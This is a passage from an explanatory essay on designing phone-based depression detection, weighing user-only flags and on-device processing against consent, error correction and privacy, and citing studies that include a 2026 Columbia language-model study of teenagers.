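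A platform or app could also show the result only to the user. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes a young woman who thought people might seek treatment earlier if they could see signs of depression in their phone use. The same article describes a University of Illinois app that tracks how people type, including their speed and use of spellcheck. Nearly 2,000 people had agreed to install it. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reports that language models could predict teenagers' depressed moods within days from smartphone data, and that the researchers are now developing an app to nudge those at risk towards more positive thoughts.

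Showing the flag only to users who have chosen to receive it keeps it from employers and parents, as long as they can't get into the user's phone. But no clinician is involved, so nobody can correct a wrong flag, and a user who gets a right one may do nothing. Wording would matter a lot. One woman in Mikal's focus group expected to feel worse if an algorithm said she was low. She would be receiving that message, though she could have decided beforehand whether she wanted it.

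Processing on the device goes further, because the user's own phone scores the posts and the score never leaves it. The company then has no score to sell, leak or hand to a court. But it can't learn how often the classifier is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often for older men than for young women, unless some users agree to send their results back. The model also has to be small enough to run on a phone. On-device processing doesn't replace consent, because a phone could keep the score private and still assess its owner's mental health without asking.
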